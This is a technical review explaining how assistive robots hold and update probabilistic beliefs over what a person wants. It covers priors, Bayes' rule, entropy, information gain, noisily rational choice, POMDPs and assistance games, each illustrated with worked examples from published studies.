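# Priors over hidden human intentions and how they guide robot questioning

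## How a robot can be unsure what a person wants

A robot that helps people rarely gets complete instructions. A person might ask for "the cup" when three are in sight, or hand over a screwdriver without explaining the job, and no sensor can measure what that person has in mind. One approach is to give the robot a list of things the person might want, with a probability for each, which it revises as the person speaks, points or acts. The robot can also use these probabilities to choose its questions. The probabilities it starts with are called its prior, and they matter a good deal because they determine whether the robot expects a question to reveal what the person wants or just waste their time.

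Roboticists borrowed most of the tools from other fields. Statisticians had worked out how to revise a belief and how to choose an informative experiment. Psychologists and economists had a formula for the behavior of people who usually, but not always, choose what is best for them. Planning researchers had a method for acting when part of the situation is hidden. One small example introduces all of these tools.

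### Three cups and one question

A person says "bring me the cup". The robot sees a blue cup, a red cup and a glass one. Because this person mostly drinks from the blue cup, the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the person wanting the blue cup, 0.2 to the red one and 0.1 to the glass one.

The *hidden intention* is what the person wants or means, which the robot cannot observe and has to infer. The three cups form the *hypothesis space*, the set of intentions to which the robot can give a probability above zero. A mug in the dishwasher is outside that set, so its probability stays at zero whatever the person answers. The numbers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are the *prior*, the probabilities the robot holds before a particular piece of evidence arrives. This robot has already heard a request and watched some breakfasts, so its numbers are prior only to what the person says next. Its *belief* is the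 set of current probabilities, given all the evidence so far.

Working systems look much like this. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) starts with requests such as "bring me a drink", paired with photographs of rooms on a university campus. A vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text, lists the N drinks in view, and each gets the same probability, 1/N. *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) has such a model score the candidates, then multiplies each score by how well the candidate fits the person's pointing gesture. Its robot can therefore end up with lopsided numbers like those for the cups.

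Now the robot asks, "the blue one?" To learn anything from the reply it needs an *answer model*, the assumed probability of each answer given each possible intention. Suppose that answers are right 90% of the time, whichever cup the person wants. Then a person who wants the blue cup says yes with probability 0.9, and a person who wants either of the others says yes, by mistake, with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule combines the answer model with the prior:

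P(intention | answer) = P(answer | intention) × P(intention) / P(answer)

The denominator, P(answer), is the sum of the numerator over all the intentions in the hypothesis space. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Cup | Prior | Chance of "yes" | Prior × chance | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.955 | 0.206 |
| Red | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.529 |
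| Glass | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.265 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.66 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The total probability of a yes is 0.66, of which blue accounts for 0.63, so after a yes the probability of blue is 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955. Odds give the same result more quickly. The prior odds on blue are 7 to 3, and a yes is nine times as likely from someone who wants blue as from someone who doesn't, so the new odds are 63 to 3, or 21 to 1. After a no, the robot is less sure what the person wants, because red is now most likely at 0.529 but blue is still quite possible at 0.206.

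The result here depends as much on the answer model as on the prior. Lu and colleagues assume that people answer yes-or-no questions without error, so a yes would raise the probability of blue to 1, while a no would leave red at two thirds and glass at one third. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but a mistaken answer can rule out the right cup permanently, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Their robot asks at most one question before it acts, so it would not have discovered the mistake anyway. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses graded scores instead for a robot that helps with cooking. When the robot asks whether the dish should be warm or chilled, a language model scores how strongly each answer goes with each dish, so "warm" favours oatmeal over a parfait.

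### Measuring the uncertainty

To compare beliefs, the robot needs a number for how spread out they are. The usual one is *entropy*:

H = −Σ P(h) × log₂ P(h)

The sum runs over all intentions h, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Certainty has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For the cups, blue contributes 0.360, red 0.464 and glass 0.332, for a total of about 1.16 bits. Red contributes more than blue, although it is less likely, because an intention's contribution shrinks as it gets close to certain. If the robot had no idea which of the three the person wanted, and used the uniform prior of Terashima and colleagues, the entropy would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The breakfasts therefore reduced the entropy by about 0.43 bits.

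A yes lowers the entropy from 1.16 to 0.31 bits, but a no raises it to 1.46, leaving the robot less sure than before it asked. An honest answer can have this effect when it contradicts a confident belief. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) states the general result that new data reduce entropy on average, but not necessarily in every case.

That average is the standard measure of a question. The *expected information gain* is the fall in entropy that the robot expects before it hears the answer. It takes the entropy after each possible answer, weights it by the probability of that answer, and subtracts the total from the present entropy:

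EIG(question) = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

The expected entropy after the person answers "the blue one?" is 0.66 × 0.31 + 0.34 × 1.46, or about 0.70 bits, so the gain is about 0.46 bits. The gain is never negative, and it is zero only when the answer is unrelated to the intention, as with a question about the weather.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this criterion in 1956 for choosing scientific experiments, and a robot's question is a small experiment. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the criterion requires only a process that can draw an intention from the prior and simulate an answer based on it. Builders still simplify the calculation. Ghose and colleagues, for example, treat every answer as equally likely when they average. In the cup example, this would give a gain of 0.27 bits instead of 0.46,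 because it gives the unhelpful "no" far more weight than the prior does. The error is small when the answers are about equally likely and grows as the prior gets stronger.

### How often people choose the better option

The flat 90% is crude. People hardly ever get it wrong when one option is much better for them, and they may as well toss a coin when two are nearly the same. The usual refinement is the *noisily rational* model of choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

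P(choice c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is how good option c is for the person under the given intention, the sum runs over all available options c′, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. With two options, the probabilities depend only on β times the difference in r. If the right answer is worth 1 more to the person than the wrong one, β = 2.2 gives right answers 90% of the time, as in the answer model of the cup example. If the difference is 0.1, the same person answers correctly only 55% of the time.

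The formula also applies to behaviour other than answering questions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of behaviour as choices from a set of options, which may be unstated. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can treat this as a preference for one course of events over the other and update by Bayes' rule. The paper also gives a reason for the formula's exponential shape. Suppose a designer assumes only that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the distributions that satisfy this assumption, the noisily rational one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions.

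Much of the earlier work set β to 1 or chose a value by intuition. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured it in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They told the person which goal to pursue, collected a few responses, and chose the β that made those responses most probable. In simulated grid worlds, the measured value led to much better inferences than β = 1 when the simulated person made many mistakes, and did nearly as well as the true value. Setting β too high is worse than setting it too low because it makes the robot overconfident, so they advise erring on the low side. In the cups example, if answers are right only 70% of the time, a yes justifies a belief of 0.845 in blue, but a robot that assumes 90% will hold a belief of 0.955.

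*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns the training of language models on human comparisons, raises the more basic objection that a fixed β treats every departure from the best choice as uniform noise. If a person says yes to whatever the robot offers first, out of politeness, the errors are all in the same direction, and asking again won't average them out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for richer models of human limits, and mentions an alternative from marketing research in which people choose the best option after random disturbances to each one's value. The objection seems right in principle, but Ghosal and colleagues found that a measured β improved inference for real participants and even for simulated people with systematic biases. The formula is therefore a fair first model if the builder is willing to collect calibration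 data, but using the default β is risky.

### Acting while unsure

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, combines belief and action in one model of step-by-step decisions where part of the state is hidden. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, list its parts: states, actions and observations; probabilities for how actions change the state and for what the robot then observes; a reward; a discount on later rewards; and an initial belief. In the cup example, the hidden part of the state is which cup the person wants. The robot can fetch one of the three cups or ask, and its observations are the person's answers. The answer model gives the observation probabilities, and the prior is the initial belief. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief. In the textbook case, a tiger is behind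 one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the door that seems safe after listening once gives an average reward of −6.5. After two results that agree, the average is about 6.7. The value of gathering information thus comes from how it improves later actions, so the robot needs no separate rule to make it seek information.

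An *assistance game* includes the person as a player. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on, but both know the prior over the possibilities. The robot can learn that the human wants coffee, for example, without coming to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP, and that the robot needs only the current state and its belief, not the rest of the history. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapt the game to conversation, with requests, questions, answers and corrections as moves. Their game also becomes a POMDP once the designer chooses a model of how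 the user behaves. Assistance games were long limited to small problems. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies mostly had around ten possible goals or fewer, whereas its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

The second player changes the answer model, because a person who knows that the robot is learning may choose actions in order to teach it. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that the robot's belief update depends on the human's whole policy, including what the person would have done with other goals. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips. A robot that started with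 all preferences equally likely, and took this for ordinary self-interested work, would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, although 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.04 but gains 3.2 if the robot infers that it should make 50 of each.

### Why a single best guess is not enough

A robot could keep only its most likely guess, the blue cup, and discard the rest of its belief. If it had to fetch something at once and all mistakes were equally bad, it would lose nothing, since the blue cup is also the best choice under the full belief. But if it can ask questions, treating the guess as certain prevents it from telling which ones are useful. Blue then has a probability of 1 and the belief has an entropy of zero, so every question has an expected information gain of zero, and "The blue one?" scores no higher than a question unrelated to the cups.

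A confidence score only partly solves this problem. A robot that stores "blue, 0.7" has reason to ask a question, but the remaining 0.3 could all belong to red, or to glass, or be spread over ten cups in the next room, and each case calls for a different question. Rainforth and colleagues raise the same objection to experiments that start from a point estimate, because the design then relies on a guess about what the experiment is meant to find out.

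Language-model agents have a similar problem in conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that make a confident assumption about the user early on and never recover from it. The paper attributes this failure to agents not reliably tracking their uncertainty.

Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP*, argued against repeatedly carrying out the current best guess, and built a simulated robot that acted to reduce the entropy of its beliefs instead. Twenty-two people each had to teach it where to put one of three balls, and could communicate only by pressing the space bar to approve of what it was doing. The robot was right every time, but slower than one controlled by a hidden human, partly because it waited until it was 98% confident. Its model also allowed a 0.5%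 chance of an accidental press at each half-second step. In one trial the teacher pressed the bar by mistake after three seconds, while the wrong ball was lit. The robot's belief in that ball rose sharply, and it picked the ball up and began trying out places for it. But it still gave some probability to the other balls and to the press having been a mistake. Both probabilities grew as time passed without another press, and at 36 seconds the robot put the ball down and went looking for a different one.

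## Choosing what the probabilities range over

The robot could put the wrong ball down at 36 seconds only because Woodward and Wood had designed it to allow for accidental presses. Designers make choices like this before anyone sets a probability. These choices determine what the robot can be unsure about, and therefore what it can learn from an answer and which questions are worth asking. The ball-moving robot is a good first example because it is simple enough to describe completely.

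### Twenty-four tasks and one key

Each teacher had a card specifying a ball to move, a second ball, and how far apart the two should end up. The robot represents this hidden task with three variables: the ball to move, the reference ball and one of four distances. Any of the three balls can move, and either of the remaining two can be the reference, which makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 tasks. Every trial started from a uniform prior over these tasks, with an entropy of log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits.

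The robot asks its questions by acting. It lights, picks up or slides a ball, and the teacher either presses the space bar or doesn't. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so finding one of 24 equally likely tasks takes at least 4.58 answers on average, even without errors. The robot gets an answer every half-second because silence counts as an answer, but most silences carry very little information.

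A fourth hidden variable represents the teacher's state of mind at each half-second step. It has five values: waiting, pressing by mistake, approving the ball to move, approving the reference ball, and approving the distance. The robot observes a press whenever the value is not waiting, so it knows that the teacher pressed but not why. The chance of a mistake is 0.005 at every step. The chance of an approval depends on what the robot is doing. When the robot lights the right ball, the chance rises from zero to 0.1 per step over two seconds, then fades over two seconds after the light goes off. Woodward and Wood set these numbers by intuition.

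Suppose the teacher presses when ball 1 has been lit for two seconds. If ball 1 is the one to move, the probability of a press at that step was 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.105; otherwise it was 0.005. The press therefore raises the belief in ball 1 from one third to 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.005 + 0.005), or 0.913. The probability that the press was an accident is 13%, which includes accidental presses made while the right ball was lit. If the same numbers hold for the four distances, one press at the right distance raises the belief in it to 0.875, and a second raises it to 0.993.

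A press raises the odds and silence lowers them, but slowly. Each half-second step in which the robot displays the right thing and the teacher doesn't press multiplies the odds on that thing by about 0.9. It takes about 29 such steps to cancel one press, and many steps provide no evidence on the point. This helps explain why the robot needed half a minute to recover from the mistaken press.

The robot chooses an action by looking five steps, or 2.5 seconds, ahead. It works through the possible sequences of actions and presses, calculates the entropy of its belief after each step, and takes the action with the lowest expected total. Using the total favours actions that reduce entropy early. The entropy measures only uncertainty about the 24 tasks, so finding out what a press meant is useful only as far as it helps to identify the task. The 98% threshold for stopping applies to one complete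 task, so a robot that is independently 99% sure of each of the three parts does not stop, because it is only 97% sure of the whole. At the threshold, at most 0.23 of the original 4.58 bits are left.

Entropy is a convenient cost function, but it doesn't account for the consequences of mistakes. It penalizes confusing two neighbouring distances as much as confusing two balls, even if the person would hardly notice the difference in distance. Woodward and Wood suggest replacing it with the human's own cost function, which the robot would also have to infer.

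Each teacher taught the POMDP robot once and the human-controlled one once, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both robots were always right. On a ten-point scale of intelligence, the teachers gave the POMDP robot an average of 8.26 and the human-controlled one 9.30. Woodward and Wood report that the gap was not significant, but this doesn't show that the two seemed equally intelligent, since all but one of the teachers rated the human-controlled robot at least as high as the other. The POMDP robot was slower but always finished in under a minute. The people controlling the other robot often declared the task finished after a single press at the final position. The POMDP robot always tried other distances first and waited for a second press, as one would expect if a single press left it only about 88% sure. The experiment shows that the design works for one object, one key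 and a group of students.

### What the person meant by a signal

A simpler robot could do without the fourth variable. The figures of 0.105 and 0.005 are already sums over the possible reasons for a press, and a robot that used only these totals would reach the same belief about ball 1 after the first press. But it would have to interpret a second press the same way whatever the reason for the first, even though the second press's likely meaning depends on that reason. If the teacher was approving ball 1, they are now waiting for the robot to find the reference ball, and another press probably concerns that. If the first press was an accident, they are still waiting for the right ball to light up.

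Keeping the reason for each press also lets the robot reinterpret earlier presses. After the trials, Woodward and Wood labelled every press with its true meaning and compared the labels with the robot's beliefs. For each kind of press, the robot gave the correct interpretation a higher probability at the end of the trial than at the moment of the press, and the final probability was close to 1. The probability rose most for mistaken presses, which the robot at first took for approval.

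The task variable stays the same throughout a trial, while the variable for the teacher's momentary meaning can change every half-second. If a single variable represented both, the robot could explain an odd press only by supposing that the teacher now wanted something else. Separating them makes the robot's belief larger, since 24 tasks and five meanings make 120 combinations at each step, not counting the record of earlier lights and presses that the model also needs.

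A robot that treats the meaning of a signal as a variable can ask what the signal meant. Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, go further and propose modelling the teacher as an agent with beliefs about the task and the robot. Such a robot could interrupt to check whether the teacher meant an earlier signal, or point out that the teacher had misunderstood one of its questions. The paper includes no experiment. The computation grows exponentially with the number of layers of beliefs about beliefs, how far ahead the robot plans, and the complexity of the state.

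Sometimes the ambiguity lies in a person's habits. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) gives the example of a driver who slows down in front of an autonomous car. The driver may be showing the car that it should slow down too, or inviting it to overtake. The paper proposes a joint belief over what the person wants to teach and how the person teaches, which the robot updates with Bayes' rule after each action.

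Their test case is a robot that learns which screws count as short. A person points to one short screw at a time. Some people choose the longest short screw, which marks the boundary, and others choose a short screw at random. Suppose there are ten screws, of lengths 1 to 10, every boundary is equally likely and nobody makes mistakes. The person points to screw 4. If the robot assumes that people mark the boundary, it is certain that the boundary is at 4. If it assumes that they choose at random, it gives that boundary a probability of 0.23. If it treats both habits as equally likely, the probability is 0.60. If the person then points to screw 7, this third robot learns that the boundary is at least 7 and that the person chooses at random. A robot that had assumed boundary-marking could not explain the second gesture.

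In simulations with 100,000 users and noisy choices, the joint belief led to fewer sorting errors than assuming either habit. This held over repeated interactions even when 90% of the users marked the boundary and the robot's prior gave each habit a 50% probability. But Losey and O'Malley assume that each person's habit is constant, so their variable can't represent a single slip of the finger, whereas the ball-moving robot's can. A robot in a home might need one variable for habits and another for slips.

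*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) separates what people value from what they notice. Someone comparing two robot movements may look only at the speed and ignore how close the arm came to a vase. Their answer then gives no information about how much they care about the vase. The model therefore includes a separate attention setting for each feature in each question. The robot fixes these settings in advance, based on which features it expects the question to draw attention to, so they are assumptions about the person rather than inferences from the answers.

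### Five kinds of belief

Robots' tasks vary widely, so a set of 24 combinations suits few of them. In *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025) use "intent" to cover the path and force a person has in mind for the next moment, goals, roles such as leader and follower, plans, and preferences. The table compares five common choices.

| Probabilities over | Form of the belief | Main computing cost | A question it allows |
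|---|---|---|---|
| Listed goals | One number per goal | Grows with the number of goals, and of plans for reaching each | "The blue one?" |
| Types of person | One number per type | Planning for every mixture of types | "Shall I wait until all the screws are in?" |
| Intended motion | A predicted movement with a spread around it | Low enough for constant updating | A slight nudge |
| Reward weights | Samples, or a mean and covariance | Drawing samples, or storing a large covariance | "Do you prefer this route or that one?" |
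| Goals in sentences | A changing list of sentences with scores | Calls to a language model; exact inference is out of reach | "Is there anything the guests can't eat?" |

### Fixed lists and types of person

Probabilities over a list of goals are the easiest kind of belief to inspect, and they can support subtle inferences. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of a system called CLIPS in a simulated world. In it, a person wants one of four gems, most of them behind locked doors, and a robot can fetch keys and open doors. CLIPS treats the goal, the joint plan for reaching it, the decision to speak, the command and the words as separate variables. It starts with equal probabilities for the goals and updates them after each step by Bayes' rule, using the probability that a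 person with each goal and plan would have acted and spoken as this one did. A language model provides the probability of the words.

Because the command is only a partial summary of the plan, the robot can infer more than its literal meaning. In one problem, the person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and the robot brings both. Over 30 such problems, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. People who saw the same scenes averaged 0.67. A perfect score was impossible because some problems were deliberately ambiguous.

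Zhi-Xuan and colleagues update the probabilities only on what the person did, even though the person's plan includes actions for the robot. If the robot's own behaviour also counted as evidence about the plan, a robot that had stood still so far would infer that the person has a goal for which they need no help.

CLIPS considers every combination of goal and plan, which is exact but becomes impractical when there are many goals, plans and commands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest concentrating the computation on the likeliest combinations. They leave asking questions to future work. A list of combinations is well suited to it, though, because any question that divides the list into groups can be useful.

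A belief over types of person is much smaller. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) studied a job in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. An algorithm grouped 18 people's demonstrations into two types. A "safe" person wants the robot to wait until all the screws are in place, and an "efficient" one wants it to drill each screw straight away. The type is the only hidden variable, so a single probability describes the belief. If the types are equally likely, the entropy is one bit, and one reliable answer would identify the person's type.

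Updating one number takes almost no computation. Most of the computation goes into planning what to do at each level of uncertainty, which Nikolaidis and colleagues handled with an approximate POMDP solver. In a second task with 2,000 states, a robot held a box while a worker finished its two sides. The worker first moved right, which raised the probability that they wanted to start with the right side, but the robot kept still. When the worker then moved left, the probability that they wanted to start with the left side rose enough for the robot to turn that side towards them.

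Each type includes a complete set of preferences, so the robot can adapt after very little evidence. In simulations, its performance held up even when the person placed the screws in an unexpected order, whereas a robot that had learned only from that person's demonstrations did worse. The weakness is that the method assumes everyone fits a type. Someone who wanted the first screw drilled at once, to hold the part in place, and the other two left until the end would fit neither type.

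### Movements as evidence and as intentions

Someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick gives away something about the goal with every movement. Many systems keep a list of goals and use the movement as evidence. In one common method, the robot adds the distance covered so far to the distance still to go, and subtracts the length of the direct route from the start. The result is the detour the person would have made if they wanted that object, and the noisily rational model makes long detours exponentially unlikely:

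P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−β × detour)

Suppose two cups are equally likely, each about a metre from the arm, and the person has moved the arm half a metre straight towards the first, so the detour for that cup is zero. If the second cup is off to the side at a right angle, its detour is 0.62 metres, and with β = 5 per metre the belief in the first cup is 0.96. If the cups are 20 centimetres apart, the detour for the second is under 2 centimetres and the belief in the first is only 0.52. The layout of the table can therefore matter as much as the inference method. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) arranges the objects so that the person's movements reveal the goal sooner.

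People also change their minds partway through a task. Jain and Argall's *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* assumes a 10% chance at every update that the person has switched to another goal. Before using the new evidence, the robot therefore moves 10% of each goal's probability to the other goals. With three goals, such as the blue, red and glass cups, beliefs of 0.955, 0.030 and 0.015 would become 0.862, 0.076 and 0.063. No listed goal stays at zero, and without new evidence the beliefs drift back towards uniform.

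Twelve novices tried Jain and Argall's filter with a joystick and a robot arm. When they changed goals, a method that relied on the whole path often gave high probabilities to the wrong one, and the filter did significantly better. However, the whole-path method was generally the first to recognise the right goal, so allowing for changes of mind makes the robot slower to recognise the goal when people don't change their minds. People were also significantly faster with the filter's help than without assistance. The robot gave no help until the most likely goal was at least 30 percentage points ahead of the next, because helping towards the wrong goal can be worse than doing nothing.

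More recent systems use similar beliefs. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) again starts with equal probabilities and a noisily rational user, with β = 10. Jain and Argall's lower fitted value of 0.045 doesn't imply that their users were less rational, because β depends on how the designer penalizes deviations. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) adds the operator's gaze as evidence. The operator steers directly when the belief's entropy is high, and the robot takes over as the entropy falls.

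A robot can also assign probabilities to movements instead of goals. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), many shared-control methods represent the intended motion as a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the user's current input. The robot needs to store only a centre and a spread, and it can follow a gesture towards an object it has no label for. But a bell curve has a single peak, so if a person might steer around either side of a table, it puts the highest probability in the middle, where the table is.

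Richer models learn whole movements. Cardona and colleagues describe probabilistic movement primitives, which store a distribution over complete motions and use the first part of a new motion to predict the rest. They need little data and run fast enough to guide a robot's reflexes, but they predict only a short time ahead and depend on the library of motions they were built from. *GUIDER* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses what the robot sees and how the arm moves to build a belief over the objects the person might grasp, without a preset list of goals, and it also accounts for which grasps are feasible.

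A question about the next second of movement is hard to put into words, but the robot can ask it physically. Cardona and colleagues explain that when a person and a robot carry something together, a POMDP can lead the robot to turn the object slightly and see how the person responds. Such movements have to be gentle enough to be safe.

### Weights for what the person cares about

Sometimes the goal is obvious and the person's preferences about how to reach it are not. A delivery robot may know the address without knowing whether the customer minds it crossing the grass. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, represent these preferences as a reward for each route:

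R(route) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The features are measurable, such as the length of the path and the amount of grass it crosses. The robot is unsure about the weights, w, which measure how much the person cares about each feature and whether they want more or less of it. Tung and colleagues start by treating all weight vectors of length 1 or less as equally likely. They need such a limit because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of the routes unchanged.

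There are infinitely many possible weights, so the robot can't store a probability for each. After a few answers, the belief may also have an irregular shape that no simple formula describes. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) and *CRED* therefore both store the belief as a set of samples. An adaptive Metropolis algorithm generates them by moving through the possible weights and spending more time where the probability is higher, so likely weights appear more often in the set.

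Suppose the robot has only three samples, with weights on saving time and avoiding grass of (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). It makes a preference query, showing the person two behaviours and asking which they prefer. Route A saves two units of time compared with route B but crosses two more units of grass. With β = 1, the three samples give probabilities of 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23 that the person will choose A. If the person chooses A, the probabilities the robot assigns to the samples change from one third each to 0.51, 0.33 and 0.15, so no sample is ruled out. A real system would use many more samples and draw new ones after each answer.

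The samples can also be used to choose questions. Tung and colleagues plan the best route for each of several different samples, as if that sample were correct, and look for an informative pair of routes to ask about. Answering a preference query is easier for people than stating a weight as a number. But each answer gives at most one bit of information, and the weights can represent preferences only about features on the designer's list.

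Sampling takes a lot of computation when the reward is a neural network with thousands of parameters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead use a Gaussian belief, whose mean is the best estimate of the parameters and whose covariance matrix gives the uncertainty in each parameter and the correlations between them. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the mean and covariance using a linear approximation to the answer model. Each update needs only the latest answer, whereas the methods they compared it with reprocessed all the earlier ones.

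The covariance matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. In the networks Zhou and Biyik mostly used, the connections between the two hidden layers alone have 4,160 parameters, which would require a matrix with over 17 million entries. They therefore let the parameters vary in only 200 combinations, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. In tests with 60 questions, mostly with simulated answers, this method was about five times as fast as training several separate networks and over 40 times as fast as a sampling method, and it predicted preferences at least as well overall.

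The drawback is again that a Gaussian belief has only one peak. If a person wanted the robot either close by, ready to help, or well out of the way, and the robot didn't know which, the belief would centre on a middling distance that suits neither wish. Zhou and Biyik met a related problem when they combined answers from many people with different preferences, and none of the methods they tested predicted well. They suggest that a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of weighted guesses, could hold several peaks but would update more slowly.

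### Goals written as sentences

A person planning a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and remember only when asked that it must not contain dairy. Ma and colleagues use this example to argue against a fixed list of goals, since the robot can't list every possible cake in advance and the person may not have decided every detail when the conversation starts. In their version of the assistance game, goals are sentences, and the set of goals can grow, shrink and change as people talk. The robot's reward is the number of current goals it satisfies.

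This belief can express almost anything a person can say, and anyone can read it. It also suits open questions, because the answer can add a goal missing from the robot's list, while the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "the blue one?" can only move probability between goals already on it. But exact inference is intractable, so Ma and colleagues approximate it with a language model that proposes, removes and ranks goals, with no guarantee that the result is close to the exact one.

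Writing goals as sentences complicates the arithmetic. "Vanilla cake" and "no dairy" can both be true, so the probabilities have to range over sets of goals, and ten compatible goals make 1,024 possible sets. Two sentences can also mean the same thing. If the robot gives 0.5 to "no dairy" and 0.5 to "dairy is fine", the entropy is one bit. If it splits the first into "no dairy" and "dairy-free", with 0.25 each, the entropy rises to 1.5 bits, although the robot is no less sure about the cake. It might then waste a question on the difference between the two phrases. Builders who want to choose questions by information gain therefore have to merge paraphrases first.

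One compromise is to leave the full range of goals open-ended but consider only a few at a time. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does this for a person steering a robot arm through household jobs such as opening a cabinet. The robot selects goals that are plausible in the current scene, infers which one the person has in mind, and uses that inference to give help the person can override. A particle filter keeps the number of guesses manageable. The paper calls the choice of goals critical because the robot assumes that the true goal is among them.

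## Setting the first probabilities from symmetry, demonstrations and earlier users

After deciding what the robot can be unsure about, the designer needs to give each goal, type of person or set of weights a starting probability. This prior has the most influence before the person's answers outweigh it, so it remains influential throughout if the robot asks only two or three questions.

### Equal probabilities

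Several of the robots described so far start with equal probabilities. The argument from symmetry is that a robot has no reason to favour either of two possibilities if nothing it knows distinguishes them. A uniform prior also needs no data and excludes none of the listed possibilities. But the designer still has to decide what counts as one possibility, and the best first question can depend on that decision.

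Suppose a robot waiter serves four pasta dishes, two of them with red sauce, and one salad. One designer treats all five dishes as equally likely and gives each a probability of 0.2. Another treats the two types of food as equally likely, giving 0.5 to salad and 0.5 to pasta, then divides the pasta half equally so that each pasta dish gets 0.125. Both can call their prior uniform. If customers always answer correctly, the expected information gain of a question with two answers is the entropy of the answer, so the best question is the one whose two answers are closest to equally likely.

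| First question | Gain with equal weight on dishes | Gain with equal weight on types |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it a red-sauce dish?" | 0.971 bits | 0.811 bits |
| "Pasta or salad?" | 0.722 bits | 1 bit |

If each dish gets equal weight, the chance of a red-sauce dish is 0.4 and the chance of salad is 0.2, so the question about sauce comes closer to an even split. If each type gets equal weight, the chance of red sauce falls to 0.25 and the chance of salad rises to 0.5, so the question about salad splits the probability evenly. If red-sauce pasta, other pasta and salad each get a third, the two questions tie at 0.918 bits.

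Choosing the wrong prior makes little difference here if the robot can keep asking. When all five dishes are equally likely, a robot that starts by asking about the sauce needs 2.4 questions on average to identify the dish, and one that starts with "pasta or salad?" needs 2.6. When half the customers want salad, the averages are 2.25 and 2.0. The mistake matters more if the robot has to bring something without asking. A robot that gives every dish equal weight has no reason to prefer the salad, so it may bring a pasta dish, and if half the customers want salad, each pasta dish is right only one time in eight.

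The right prior depends on how people order, so symmetry can't determine it. Equal weight on dishes is probably more accurate if the kitchen offers four pasta dishes because pasta sells, but equal weight on types may be better if it just happens to have four sauces. Counting what people ordered from a week of receipts would be more useful than either argument.

Continuous quantities have the same problem. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, imagine an autonomous car that gives equal probability to every merging speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour, so the midpoint of its belief is 25. The designer could have described the same preference as the time taken to cover a mile, which ranges from 120 to 180 seconds. A uniform prior over these times has its midpoint at 150 seconds, or 24 miles per hour. A question meant to split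 the probability in half would then use 24 miles per hour instead of 25.

### Reward weights inside a ball

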